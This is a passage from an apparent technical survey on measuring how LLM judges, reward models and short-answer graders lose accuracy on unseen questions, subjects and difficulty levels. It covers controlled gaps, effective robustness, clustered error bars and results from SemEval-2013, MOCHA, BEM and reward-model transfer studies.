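Human scores can help with that doubt. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 SQuAD questions and checking their answers. Their average score was 95.1 on the original questions, and it fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times set, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. If the Amazon questions had been ambiguous or badly labelled on a large scale, people should have lost much more. Subtracting the human loss from the average model loss leaves

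$$17.4 - 3.0 = 14.4 \text{ points}$$

that are specific to the models. People also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions, so most of their loss on Amazon probably comes from the way the researchers collected the new questions and not from the change of subject.

Two further checks concern label quality. Removing malformed questions and wrong answers from the Amazon set lowered the models' scores by only 0.09 points. However, the models' losses were smaller on questions where all the annotators had given the same answer. Annotators disagree both when a question is ambiguous and when it is merely difficult, so either could explain this pattern.

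For an evaluator, the equivalent is to have human raters judge answers from both sets. If $H_I$ and $H_T$ are their scores on the source and target sets, the adjusted gap is

$$(I - S) - (H_I - H_T).$$

Other researchers divide by human agreement instead of subtracting it. Either way, the adjustment assumes that whatever makes answers hard for people to judge also makes them hard for the evaluator. That is plausible for vague questions and mislabelled answers, but less so for a long calculation, which may be tiring for a person but easy for a model.

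### An evaluator tuned on the target questions

The most direct way to find out how well an evaluator could do on the target set is to tune one for it. The original evaluator can then be compared with the tuned one on that set. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models on real-world shifts, recommends this comparison where the data allow it. None of its tasks involves evaluators, but the same reasoning applies. The usual comparison tests one model on two sets, so any difference in difficulty between the sets affects the gap in scores along with the shift itself. Testing two models on the same target set avoids this.

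In one task, a model trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields is tested on North American and Australian fields. Its accuracy was 77.1% on other photographs of the European fields and 51.2% on the new fields, a raw gap of 25.9 points. Some of that gap could come from differences in how densely the wheat grows, since dense wheat is harder to count. The researchers therefore trained a second model, replacing part of the European training data with half of the target photographs and keeping the total the same, and tested both models on the other half. The second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, a controlled gap of 13.7 points, about half the raw one.

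The raw gap can also be too small. In another *WILDS* task, a model identifies genetic treatments from microscope images of cells, and the new images come from experimental batches absent from the training data. The raw gap was 6.0 points (35.9% against 29.9%), but the controlled gap was 9.9 because the mixed-data model reached 39.8%. The source test set contained more images of a rare cell type on which the model did badly, which hid part of the loss.

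Low accuracy on a target group does not reliably indicate a large loss from the shift. On one set of wheat photographs from Kansas, the original model scored 53.2% and the mixed-data model scored 73.5%, a controlled gap of 20.3 points. On a set from Maricopa, Arizona, they scored 16.0% and 34.7%, a nearly equal gap of 18.7 points. The Arizona photographs were hard even for a model that had trained on others like them, partly because leaves hid some of the wheat.

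Scoring both models on the same target set also removes most of the effect of label mistakes. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, the measured value of $T - S$ is the true value multiplied by $1 - 2e$. With 10% of labels wrong, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 8, so random label errors shrink the measured gap but can't create one.

Ideally, the comparison model would train on target data alone, in the same amount as the original model's source data. None of the *WILDS* datasets has enough target data for this, so the benchmark uses mixtures. A model trained on both sets may do slightly worse on the target than one trained for it alone, so the controlled gap may be a little too small. But if the model does well on both sets, the mixture also shows that the quantity $\lambda$ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is small.

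Developers usually lack the labels to tune a second evaluator on the out-of-distribution questions for comparison. For example, a developer who tunes on school problems because nobody can label enough olympiad answers can't easily tune another evaluator on olympiad answers. *WILDS* accepts comparing one model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores when many groups have been divided at random, as with its photographs from more than 200 wildlife cameras, because the two sets should then be about equally difficult. An evaluator developer with 200 exams could likewise hold some back at random. This would test generalisation to new exams of the same general kind, but not to harder ones.

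### The untuned model as a baseline

A high score on the target set doesn't prove that the tuning carried over, since the model may have been able to judge those answers already. Clymer and colleagues therefore use two measures:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}.$$

Elicitation is meant to be the share of examples a model judges correctly out of those it is capable of judging correctly. In the example, it is 76 / 84, or 90%. Differential elicitation counts only the improvement over the untuned model, so it is 6 / 84, or 7%. The evaluator performs close to what is achievable on the target questions, but little of that performance comes from its tuning.

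To estimate $T$, Clymer and colleagues tuned on at most 650 target examples and took the best result from seven methods. They acknowledge that this can overstate what the original model could do. Tuning may teach the model a new skill, or the model may learn a shortcut in the target data. In their tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the right answers coincided perfectly with particular prompts, so they measured $T$ on a version of the data without those prompts. They computed $Z$ by choosing whichever answer's text the untuned model predicts better, not by asking the model to act as a judge.

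Both ratios are easy to misread. When the task is to choose between two answers, an evaluator that guesses at random scores 50%, so its elicitation is at least 50% even though it has learned nothing. Differential elicitation can't reach 100% unless $Z$ is zero, because its value at $S = T$ is $(T - Z)/T$. In the example this maximum is 17%, so 7% is less poor than it first appears.

The untuned model can also serve as a check on difficulty. Tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on the source set (78% to 91%) but by only 6 on the target set (70% to 76%), so 7 points of the benefit did not carry over:

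$$(I - Z_I) - (S - Z) = (I - S) - (Z_I - Z).$$

The right-hand side is the raw gap minus the untuned model's own gap. Computing it requires no tuning on target data, so it takes much less work than computing $T - S$. This measure works badly if the untuned model scores close to chance, because a harder set can't lower that score much.

Singh and colleagues report both tuned and untuned scores for their comparison of seen and unseen questions. They define

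$$\text{QuestionGen}_g = \text{Acc}_{g,\,\text{unseen}}(J_g) - \text{Acc}_{g,\,\text{seen}}(J_g).$$

Here $g$ is a group of answer-writing models, either weak or strong, and $J_g$ is a judge tuned on that group's answers. The sign is opposite to that of the generalisation gap, so a negative value means a loss on unseen questions. The same models answer the seen and unseen questions, and every pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, so neither the writers nor the share of correct answers can explain a difference in scores. For one judge based on Mistral-24B, consistent accuracy fell from 81.3% on seen questions to 71.1% on unseen ones, while the untuned model scored 37.7% and 38.0%. The unseen questions were evidently no harder for the untuned model, so the judge's loss of about 10 points must come mostly from its familiarity with the seen ones.

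Both sets of questions are in-distribution, so the result shows why the choice of ID score matters. If a developer measures $I$ on new answers to seen questions, the apparent drop in score on a new subject or level will include the drop that occurs on any unseen question.

### Distance from the expected score

The gaps of two evaluators are also hard to compare when their in-distribution scores differ. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses far more but is still slightly more accurate on the new set. Which one generalises better depends on how much accuracy models that start at 80% and at 90% normally lose.

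Taori and colleagues answer this by testing many ordinary models on both sets and fitting a line that predicts the new score from the old one. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the original set, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new set, and $\beta$ is the prediction. They fit the line after converting each accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the fitted line lowered every logit by 0.6, for instance, it would predict 68.7% for the first model and 83.2% for the second. Their effective robustness would be +6.3 and −7.2 points.

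The line already accounts for any difficulty or label noise that affects all the models equally. For the same reason, effective robustness can't reveal a loss that all evaluators share. If every evaluator lost 15 points on olympiad questions, each would lie on the line and have an effective robustness of zero.

Effective robustness can also rise when a change makes a model worse, if accuracy falls on both sets but falls less than expected on the new one. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is accuracy on the new set with the change minus accuracy without it. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of video frames. Yet for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points.

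How far to trust the result depends on how well the line fits and how many models it is fitted to. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 models, and it predicted the scores on one new set almost perfectly. The line bent sharply on a set of images that one model, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance there, while stronger ones improved rapidly. The same could happen with a question set chosen because it fools a particular judge. Few studies test close to 78 evaluators, and a line fitted to five or six has a wide margin of error.

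*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of an image model's training set alters its accuracy but not its effective robustness, which is how far its out-of-distribution accuracy lies above the line that predicts it from in-distribution accuracy. If evaluators behave the same way, tuning on more school problems could raise the score on olympiad problems, but only by as much as the higher school score would predict.

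### How much information the test contains

All these gaps are estimates, and it is easy to overstate their precision. Suppose a test set has 200 questions with 10 answers each, which makes 2,000 verdicts. An evaluator that misunderstands a question is likely to misjudge several of its answers, so the verdicts are not independent. If the correlation between verdicts on the same question (in whether they are right) is $r$, and each question has $m$ answers, then $N$ verdicts carry about as much information as

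$$\frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)r} = \frac{2{,}000}{1 + 9 \times 0.2} \approx 714$$

independent ones. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a developer would have to estimate it from the data.

Allowing for the correlation can change the conclusion. If accuracy is near 80% on two such sets, one ID and one OOD, treating all the verdicts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points on the gap, so a 3-point gap looks real. Accounting for the correlation widens the margin to about 4.1 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. More answers per question would help only a little, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 200 / 0.2 = 1,000 independent verdicts per set. Judging 5 answers to each of 400 questions would leave the original number of verdicts unchanged but be equivalent to about 1,111 independent ones.

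Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. For $n$ scores $s_{i,c}$, where $c$ is the question and $i$ the answer, the formula is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}.$$

$SE$ is the ordinary standard error and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The added sum is large when answers to the same question tend to score above or below average together. On real benchmark results, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.88 for a set of 250 mathematics problems with ten versions of each, and by 3.05 for a reading test with many questions about each passage.

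A simpler method is to average the verdicts on each question and treat the averages as the data. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how LLMs respond to people who disclose mental health problems, does this with 42 groups of related prompts. When the groups are of equal size, this method gives almost exactly the clustered standard error, although the paper describes it as conservative. Neither method is reliable with few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual intervals, including clustered ones, fail on small test sets, and that a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters does better.

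The controlled gap $T - S$ has a statistical advantage over the raw gap $I - S$ because its two evaluators judge the same answers. A developer can therefore take the difference on each question and average those differences. Evan Miller shows that this cancels some of the noise when both tend to score low on the same questions. In one of his examples, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. The raw gap's two scores can't be paired this way because they come from different questions.

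*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the choice of clusters should follow from how the researchers sampled the data or designed the experiment. If a developer picks three new subjects and draws hundreds of questions from each, clustering by question is enough for a claim about those three subjects, but a claim about new subjects in general requires clustering by subject, which gives a sample size of three.

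## Early evidence from graders of student answers

The oldest controlled evidence on new questions comes from programs that grade school science, so most of it concerns answers written by people. Students typically write a sentence or two, and their mistakes differ from those of an LLM, which can write a fluent, detailed explanation that is wrong. The results show how new questions can affect a grader, but the drop in performance may be larger or smaller when LLMs write the answers.

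### SemEval-2013 Task 7

Dzikovska and colleagues organised this competition, and nine teams entered its main task. Every program could consult the reference answer. SciEntsBank, the larger of the two collections, covers 15 areas of science. Beetle has about 3,000 answers to 56 questions on basic electricity, taken from students' conversations with a tutoring program. Annotators used five labels: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, and outside the subject (such as "I don't know"). The two-way version of the task treats everything except "correct" as incorrect.

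The organisers dropped questions that depended on charts and, in SciEntsBank, questions with several unrelated correct answers. The reference answer is therefore a better guide to correctness in this data than it often is in practice.

The three SciEntsBank test sets contain 540 new answers to seen questions, 733 answers to unseen questions, and 4,562 answers from the three held-back areas (the unseen domains). The share of correct answers is almost the same in each (43%, 41% and 42%), so it can't explain differences in accuracy between them.

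In *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Wang and Ormerod (2024) compare systems on the two-way task. CoMeT, ETS and SoftCardinality are entries from 2013, and BERT is a small language model from 2018. The last two rows show LLM graders that Wang and Ormerod built.

| System | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
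| CoMeT | 77.4% | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| ETS | 77.6% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| SoftCardinality | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| BERT | 79.8% | 72.3% | 69.9% |
| Claude 2 with retrieval | 80.1% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | 82.9% | 81.2% | 76.7% |

From ETS to Claude 2, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on seen questions and by 12.8 points on unseen domains. A developer who looked only at results on seen questions would have missed most of this progress and ranked ETS above SoftCardinality, which was far better on new questions. SoftCardinality relies on the overlap between texts, and it also beat BERT on both sets of new questions.

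The ETS team's entries show the same trade-off. Heilman and Madnani (2013), in *ETS*, wanted to combine several approaches because labelled answers may not exist for every new question and topic. They submitted quite different systems, which Dzikovska and colleagues scored by macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. The system in the table scored 0.762 on unseen answers to familiar questions, 0.602 on unseen questions and 0.543 on unseen domains. Another scored lower on unseen answers, at 0.705, but fell only to 0.688 on unseen questions and 0.683 on unseen domains.

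The first column measures performance on seen questions, so the strict generalisation gap is the second column minus the third. This gap is 0.6 points for ETS, 2.4 for BERT and 7.4 for Claude 2. Claude 2 is the most accurate of the three and has the largest gap because it did so well on the unseen questions.

### Why unseen questions can cost more than unseen domains

CoMeT was 7.3 points less accurate on unseen questions from subjects in its training data than on questions from subjects absent from that data. One likely reason is chance. SciEntsBank averages about 55 answers per question, which suggests that the 733 answers in the unseen-question set come from fewer than 20 questions. If there are 15 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2 (the value assumed in the previous section), the set gives about as much information as 69 independent verdicts. A score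 near 70% then has a margin of error of about 11 points. The unseen-domain set is larger, but it covers only three subjects.

SoftCardinality beat CoMeT by 14 points on the same answers, a gap that chance doesn't explain. Some graders rely on particular words, which can mislead them on new questions about a familiar subject. This may explain the gap, though the table alone can't confirm it. For example, "evaporated" is a good sign in an answer about separating salt from water, but it may be a sign of a mistake in an answer about separating sand from water, where the reference might mention a filter. A grader that has learned to reward the word will be wrong on the second question. In a unit on food chains, the word hardly occurs, so the grader has to fall back on general comparison with the reference. *UKP-BIU* (Zesch, Levy and colleagues, 2013) examined how features tied to particular words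 affect scores on unseen questions and domains.

The Beetle dataset, whose questions all concern one narrow subject, gives some evidence that learned graders can lose their advantage over simple word matching on new questions, even within one subject. In the two-way task, the best systems reached a macro-F1 of 0.833 on new answers to seen questions, against 0.788 for a simple baseline that measures shared words. On unseen questions, every system scored below the baseline, with the best at 0.720 against 0.725.

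### What the LLM grader takes from the labelled data

Wang and Ormerod stored the labelled training answers in a database and tuned a small retrieval model to find the ones most similar to a new answer. They left Claude untuned and gave it those examples along with the question and the reference answer. For a seen question, the examples are other students' answers to the same question, with their marks, but the database has no such answers for an unseen question.

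The researchers tested how much each input helped Claude 3 Haiku on the three-way task, which separates contradictory answers from other incorrect ones. Without the question or the reference, the grader's accuracy was 72.1% on seen questions, because it could compare the answer with labelled ones, but only 46.8% on unseen questions. Adding the question and the reference raised accuracy to 76.5% on seen questions and 73.1% on unseen ones. The grader therefore relied mainly on past marks for seen questions and on the reference for unseen ones.

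With retrieval switched off, the system scored 73.3% on unseen questions and 69.1% on unseen domains, practically the same as in the main experiment (73.1% and 68.8%). The training examples therefore contributed nothing in either case. On new questions the system is in effect an untuned LLM with a reference answer, so we can learn little from its high scores about how well tuning carries over.

When Wang and Ormerod added a fifth of the labelled test answers to the database, accuracy rose to 76.3% on unseen questions and 78.8% on unseen domains. The score on unseen domains was then higher than the score on seen questions, so the grader had mainly lacked examples of marked answers in the new subjects.

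On Beetle with all five labels, Claude 2 fell from 71.8% on seen questions to 23.4% on unseen ones, and the other two Claude models did about as badly. Labelling every answer "correct" would have scored 42%. Wang and Ormerod don't explain the result. Marked answers to other questions about similar circuits may have misled the grader, or the set-up may have been faulty.

### Learned metrics for question answering

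Around 2020, researchers began training small language models, which they called learned metrics, to score the answers of question-answering systems against a reference. LLM judges have since overtaken them, but the experiments remain useful because some tested the metrics on whole datasets held out from training. In these experiments, models wrote most of the answers, though the answers were usually short and the models much weaker than today's.

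In *MOCHA*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) collected human ratings, from 1 to 5, of 40,000 answers to questions about passages of text. The questions came from six datasets, covering film scripts, children's stories, blogs, social situations and Wikipedia articles. They used the ratings to tune LERC, a version of BERT that receives the passage, the question, the reference answer and the answer to be rated, and predicts the rating. They tuned it once on all six datasets, then six more times, each time leaving out a different dataset. The table shows the correlation between LERC's scores and the human ratings on the validation data.

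| Test dataset | Left out of tuning | Included in tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.033 |
| MCScript | 0.666 | 0.816 | 0.150 |
| CosmosQA | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.012 |
| SocialIQA | 0.777 | 0.820 | 0.043 |
| DROP | 0.760 | 0.796 | 0.036 |
| Quoref | 0.704 | 0.794 | 0.090 |

These scores are from the controlled comparison in the previous section. Agreement between human raters varied from 0.71 to 0.92 across datasets, but both scores in each row share the same agreement figure. The average loss is 0.06. Some of it may come from having less training data, because leaving out MCScript removes 23% of the examples.

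The loss was largest on MCScript, a set of simple stories, and smallest on CosmosQA, which tests common sense, so a dataset's difficulty for readers is a poor guide to the loss. Counting shared words also worked worst on MCScript, where the simplest measure had a correlation of 0.181. Training on the other five datasets may have taught LERC to rely on similar wording more than is useful on MCScript. An ablation is consistent with this explanation. Without pre-training, a version that saw only the reference and the answer reached an average of 0.742, slightly higher than the 0.726 for a version that also saw the passage and the question.

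LERC's mistakes also support this. It gave full marks to "19" when the reference was "18", and 4.3 out of 5 to "kind" when the reference was "mean". The researchers also wrote 200 pairs of answers that differ in one crucial way, such as "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor". When the relevant dataset was left out of tuning, LERC scored the better answer higher 80% of the time, compared with 67% for a general model of sentence similarity.

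### One metric on several question sets

BEM, short for BERT matching, has a narrower training set, whose questions all came from SQuAD, where answers are copied from a passage. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, tuned it on 9,090 human judgements of whether an answer could replace the reference. BEM agreed with people on 89.7% of the test pairs. LERC, which had not been tuned on SQuAD, agreed on 80.7% of the same pairs, less than the 82.9% from counting shared words with a well-chosen cut-off.

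Bulian and colleagues then tried BEM on 300 answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. They agreed with its verdicts 87% of the time, a drop of less than 3 points. The answers still came from a system that copied text from passages, so the questions had changed much more than the form of the answers.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, used BEM to grade 12 systems' answers to 301 NQ-Open questions. Its accuracy estimates were on average 7.6 percentage points lower than those of human judges. The gap was 6.3 points for DPR, which copies text from passages (52.5% against 58.8%), and 16.3 points for the LLM InstructGPT, given 64 worked examples (59.5% against 75.8%). Both systems answered the same questions, so the 10-point difference between these gaps must come from their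 answers. Part of each gap also comes from the reference lists, because the human judges could look things up and accept correct answers that the lists omitted. BEM also accepted 18 wrong answers containing unsupported details from InstructGPT when the LLM had no worked examples.

BEM did far worse on ROPES, a set of questions about cause and effect. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) marked 1,688 answers from a language model by hand and found that BEM disagreed with them on 702, an accuracy of about 58%. Counting shared words, with a cut-off of 0.5, gave 51 disagreements. Many ROPES questions ask whether something will increase or decrease, or which of two things is affected. BEM accepted "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" and "planet B" for "planet A". Words like these are close in meaning, and the SQuAD training pairs probably included few examples that would teach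 BEM to tell them apart. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and word counting gave 303 disagreements when the cut-off was 0.3, but accepting these answers would be a mistake under any marking rules.

The ROPES result is an extreme case. *PEDANTS*, a follow-up by Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), tested a similar matcher on eight question sets and found that its agreement with people was fairly stable across them. The matcher still confused pairs such as "left" and "right" when the answers were short. Prometheus 2, an LLM judge tuned on long reference answers, often marked "No." wrong when the reference was "No".

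### Which answers are hard to grade

The experiments above all compare whole sets of questions. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (May 2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues estimated how hard each answer in SciEntsBank and Beetle is to grade. They gave 17 open-weight LLMs, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, the question, the reference and the student's answer, and asked for one of the five labels. They did not tune the LLMs on these data, so the study does not measure a generalisation gap.

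Cong and colleagues used the Rasch model from item response theory, treating LLM graders as the test-takers and student answers as the test items. They added a term that allows a grader to be better or worse than usual on all the answers to one question. When they estimated how difficult each answer was to grade separately from two random halves of the graders, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.79.

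They sorted the answers into five groups by difficulty. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. Scores had to fall from group to group because the graders' own errors define the difficulty, so the differences between graders are more informative. Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate than OpenChat-3.5 overall (50.8% against 44.6%), but on the hardest answers it scored 4.1% against OpenChat's 15.9%. If a grader's accuracy fell steeply on one collection, it tended to fall steeply on the other too, with a correlation of 0.84. An average score can therefore hide a weakness that would matter more on a harder mix of answers.

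Answers were harder to grade when they were less similar to the reference answer in meaning or wording, when they seemed to contradict it, and when they were unlike other students' answers. Length made almost no difference. As difficulty rose, the graders often marked partially correct answers as fully correct, and they increasingly marked every other kind of answer as "partially correct".

These relationships are weak. The strongest is a correlation of −0.30 on SciEntsBank between difficulty and a measure of whether the reference implies the answer, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in difficulty. Labelling mistakes may account for some of the rest, since a mislabelled answer appears difficult when graders that judge it correctly are marked wrong. The 2013 organisers converted the SciEntsBank labels automatically from an older scheme and had the resources to recheck only the test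 data by hand.

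## Experiments that train judges on one set of questions and test on another

A test of a released judge can overstate how well it handles new questions if some of the test questions were in its tuning data. *OpenReward* (2025) found that the training sets of several judges, including JudgeLRM and RM-R1, overlapped substantially with RewardBench, a test for reward models and judges. Researchers who tune their own judges can avoid this problem because they know which questions are in the tuning data. They can also tune copies of one base model on different data and compare them on the same answers.

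These experiments have several limits. A base model's pretraining data may include some of the "unseen" questions. Tuning many copies takes a lot of computing power, so most of these judges have 30 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers also need labels they can trust, so they tend to use questions with checkable answers.

### Unseen questions from the same source

Singh and colleagues tuned three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B (the final number is the size in billions of parameters). They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sound judgements, direct preference optimisation (DPO) between sound and faulty ones, and the two combined. They also split the models that wrote the answers into a weak group, which got 17% to 26% of its attempts at DeepScaleR problems right, and a strong group, which got 42% to 50% right. Combining each base model, tuning method and group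 gave 18 judges for DeepScaleR, each tuned on about 70,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. They did not tune any judge on answers from its own base model, because models can be biased towards their own work.

Each judge was then tested on two sets of 2,500 pairs. One set contained new answers to questions from the tuning data, and the other contained answers to questions left out of it. The table shows each judge's consistent accuracy, in per cent, on answers from the group of writers it was tuned on.

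| Judge | Weak writers, seen | Weak writers, unseen | Change | Strong writers, seen | Strong writers, unseen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 48.1 | 46.1 | −2.1 | 46.4 | 42.2 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 44.0 | 39.4 | −4.5 | 43.7 | 40.9 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 63.4 | 58.5 | −4.9 | 65.2 | 59.3 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 48.1 | 45.9 | −2.1 | 43.3 | 43.9 | +0.6 |
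| Ministral-8B, DPO | 61.0 | 56.4 | −4.6 | 64.7 | 59.2 | −5.5 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 61.4 | 56.7 | −4.7 | 67.3 | 60.9 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 52.2 | 47.5 | −4.7 | 50.1 | 47.7 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 76.6 | 68.6 | −8.0 | 79.1 | 69.7 | −9.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | 76.9 | 71.4 | −5.5 | 81.3 | 71.1 | −10.2 |

Seventeen of the 18 judges did worse on unseen questions, and the average change was −4.9 points. Mistral-24B, the largest model, lost the most in five of the six comparisons that kept the method and group of writers the same. It was still the most accurate judge on unseen questions in all six.

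A small loss of accuracy on unseen questions is not necessarily a good sign. The SFT judges had less accuracy to lose because they had learned less from the tuning data. The one judge that improved on unseen questions, Ministral-8B with SFT, got only 43.9% of them right, 17 points less than the same model tuned with both methods. The share of the improvement over the untuned model that carried over to unseen questions is more informative. For judges tuned with both methods on strong writers' answers, that share was 76% for Mistral-24B, 82% for Ministral-8B and 86% for Llama-3.1-8B.

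Some of the smaller losses could be chance. With 2,500 pairs in each set, the margin of error on a single gap is about 2.7 points, and larger if several pairs share a question. The 17 losses are also not independent, because judges shared test questions. Better evidence comes from the untuned models, whose scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points. Subtracting each untuned model's gap reduces the average loss only from 4.9 to 4.5 points.

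Singh and colleagues tuned 12 judges from Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice set. All did worse on unseen questions, by about 1 to 4.5 points, averaging 2.8 (2.0 after subtracting the untuned models' gaps). The researchers suggest that judges' losses depend on the domain, because MMLU-Pro tests knowledge more and mathematical reasoning less. However, the MMLU-Pro judges had only 10,000 tuning pairs and went through them ten times instead of three, so the amount of training could also explain the difference.

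These gaps may arise partly because judges remember solutions. During tuning, a judge sees each question several times along with its correct answer. If it remembers that the answer to a problem is 42, it can pick the better of two new answers without following the reasoning in either. Larger models may remember more, which would fit Mistral-24B's larger losses. The experiment can't separate the effect of remembered solutions from a more general advantage on familiar problems.

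More importantly, both sets of questions are in-distribution, so the results don't show how well a judge handles a change of topic or difficulty. The researchers could have tested the first by tuning a judge on 13 of the 14 fields in MMLU-Pro and evaluating it on the remaining one, and the second by tuning on the easier DeepScaleR problems and evaluating on the harder ones.

### Shifted questions compared with shifted answers

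A change in the answers can make these same judges less accurate. Judges tuned on weak writers' answers were on average 3.6 points less accurate on strong writers' answers than on weak writers' answers to the same unseen DeepScaleR questions. But the untuned models also lost 3.5 points on average, so most of this drop comes from the strong writers' mistakes being harder to spot. It is fairer to compare judges tuned on weak answers with judges tuned on strong answers when both judge the strong ones. The judges tuned on strong answers did better in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. On weak answers, they were only 1.1 points worse than the judges tuned on weak answers.

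An older study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), changed the questions and the answers separately. It used a reward model released by the open-source project OpenAssistant. The model's training data included English texts with competing summaries, where the text serves as the question and the summaries as the answers. The researchers machine-translated texts, summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

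| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the text lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6, so this reward model was much more sensitive to a shift in the answers, possibly because it made little use of the text. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the text at random, and even when the text was completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. The reward model could often pick the better summary from the summaries alone, perhaps because one was better written. An evaluator that doesn't use the question loses little accuracy when the question changes, but it will also fail to penalise a fluent summary of the wrong article.

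Machine translation also doesn't represent the changes developers usually worry about very well, because it changes the language but not the topic or difficulty. It can blur the differences between two summaries, while the labels still refer to the English originals. Part of the 6.6-point loss may therefore come from translation damaging the answers, rather than from the reward model being unfamiliar with them.

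A learned judge's performance drops less on answers from a new model when its training data include answers from several models. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an AI agent had succeeded at a task from the record of its actions and their results. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. On unseen tasks, the average AUROC was 0.86 when the records came from the same agent model as the training data and 0.79 when they came from a different one. Training on records from two agent models raised the AUROC on a third to 0.84. The predictor received four successes and four failures from each new task as examples, so the tasks were more familiar to it than a new question is to an ordinary judge.

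### Changes of subject and difficulty

Clymer and colleagues changed the questions far more than Singh and colleagues did. They built 69 pairs of source and target datasets, covering eight categories of shift. A reward model had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, so random guessing would score 50%. Most of the results are for LLaMA-30B tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

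Some shifts are large changes in subject or difficulty. The researchers tuned on programming and tested on US history, tuned on cooking and tested on mathematics, or tuned on easy problems and tested on hard ones in the same subject. They defined difficulty by how many English speakers would be able to evaluate the task. Other shifts test for a particular failure, such as preferring an answer because it is short or because it repeats a common human mistake.

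Reward models did well on many of the large shifts. After tuning on Python programming, LLaMA-30B judged US history questions with 84% accuracy and 87% elicitation, which implies that the best accuracy after tuning on the target data was about 97%. One table caption in the paper gives 90% rather than 84%, so the exact accuracy is uncertain. Tuning on easy Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, gave 75% on much harder ones. The paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and elicitation in another, but the two can't differ much if the best accuracy is close to 100%, as it was for most of the targets. Tuning on ordinary Python carried over almost completely to a version with altered rules, with 96% elicitation.

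Much of this performance came from what the model could do before tuning. Across the large shifts, LoRA's average differential elicitation, which counts only the improvement over the untuned model, was 7%. A developer who tested only the tuned model on US history could easily think the programming examples had taught it an ability it mostly had already.

Results were much worse on the probing shifts. Several of the reward models in this table were tuned on subjects that had seemed to transfer well. All the figures are accuracies.

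| Tuned on | Tested on | Untuned | Tuned on source | Best when tuned on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 40.7% | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Programming | Science questions with a request for a wrong answer | 18.4% | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying | 48.3% | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Raven's matrices | Logic questions that tempt people into an error | 36.8% | 13.2% | 100.0% |
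| Raven's matrices | Tests of telling users what they want to hear | 51.6% | 94.4% | 96.8% |

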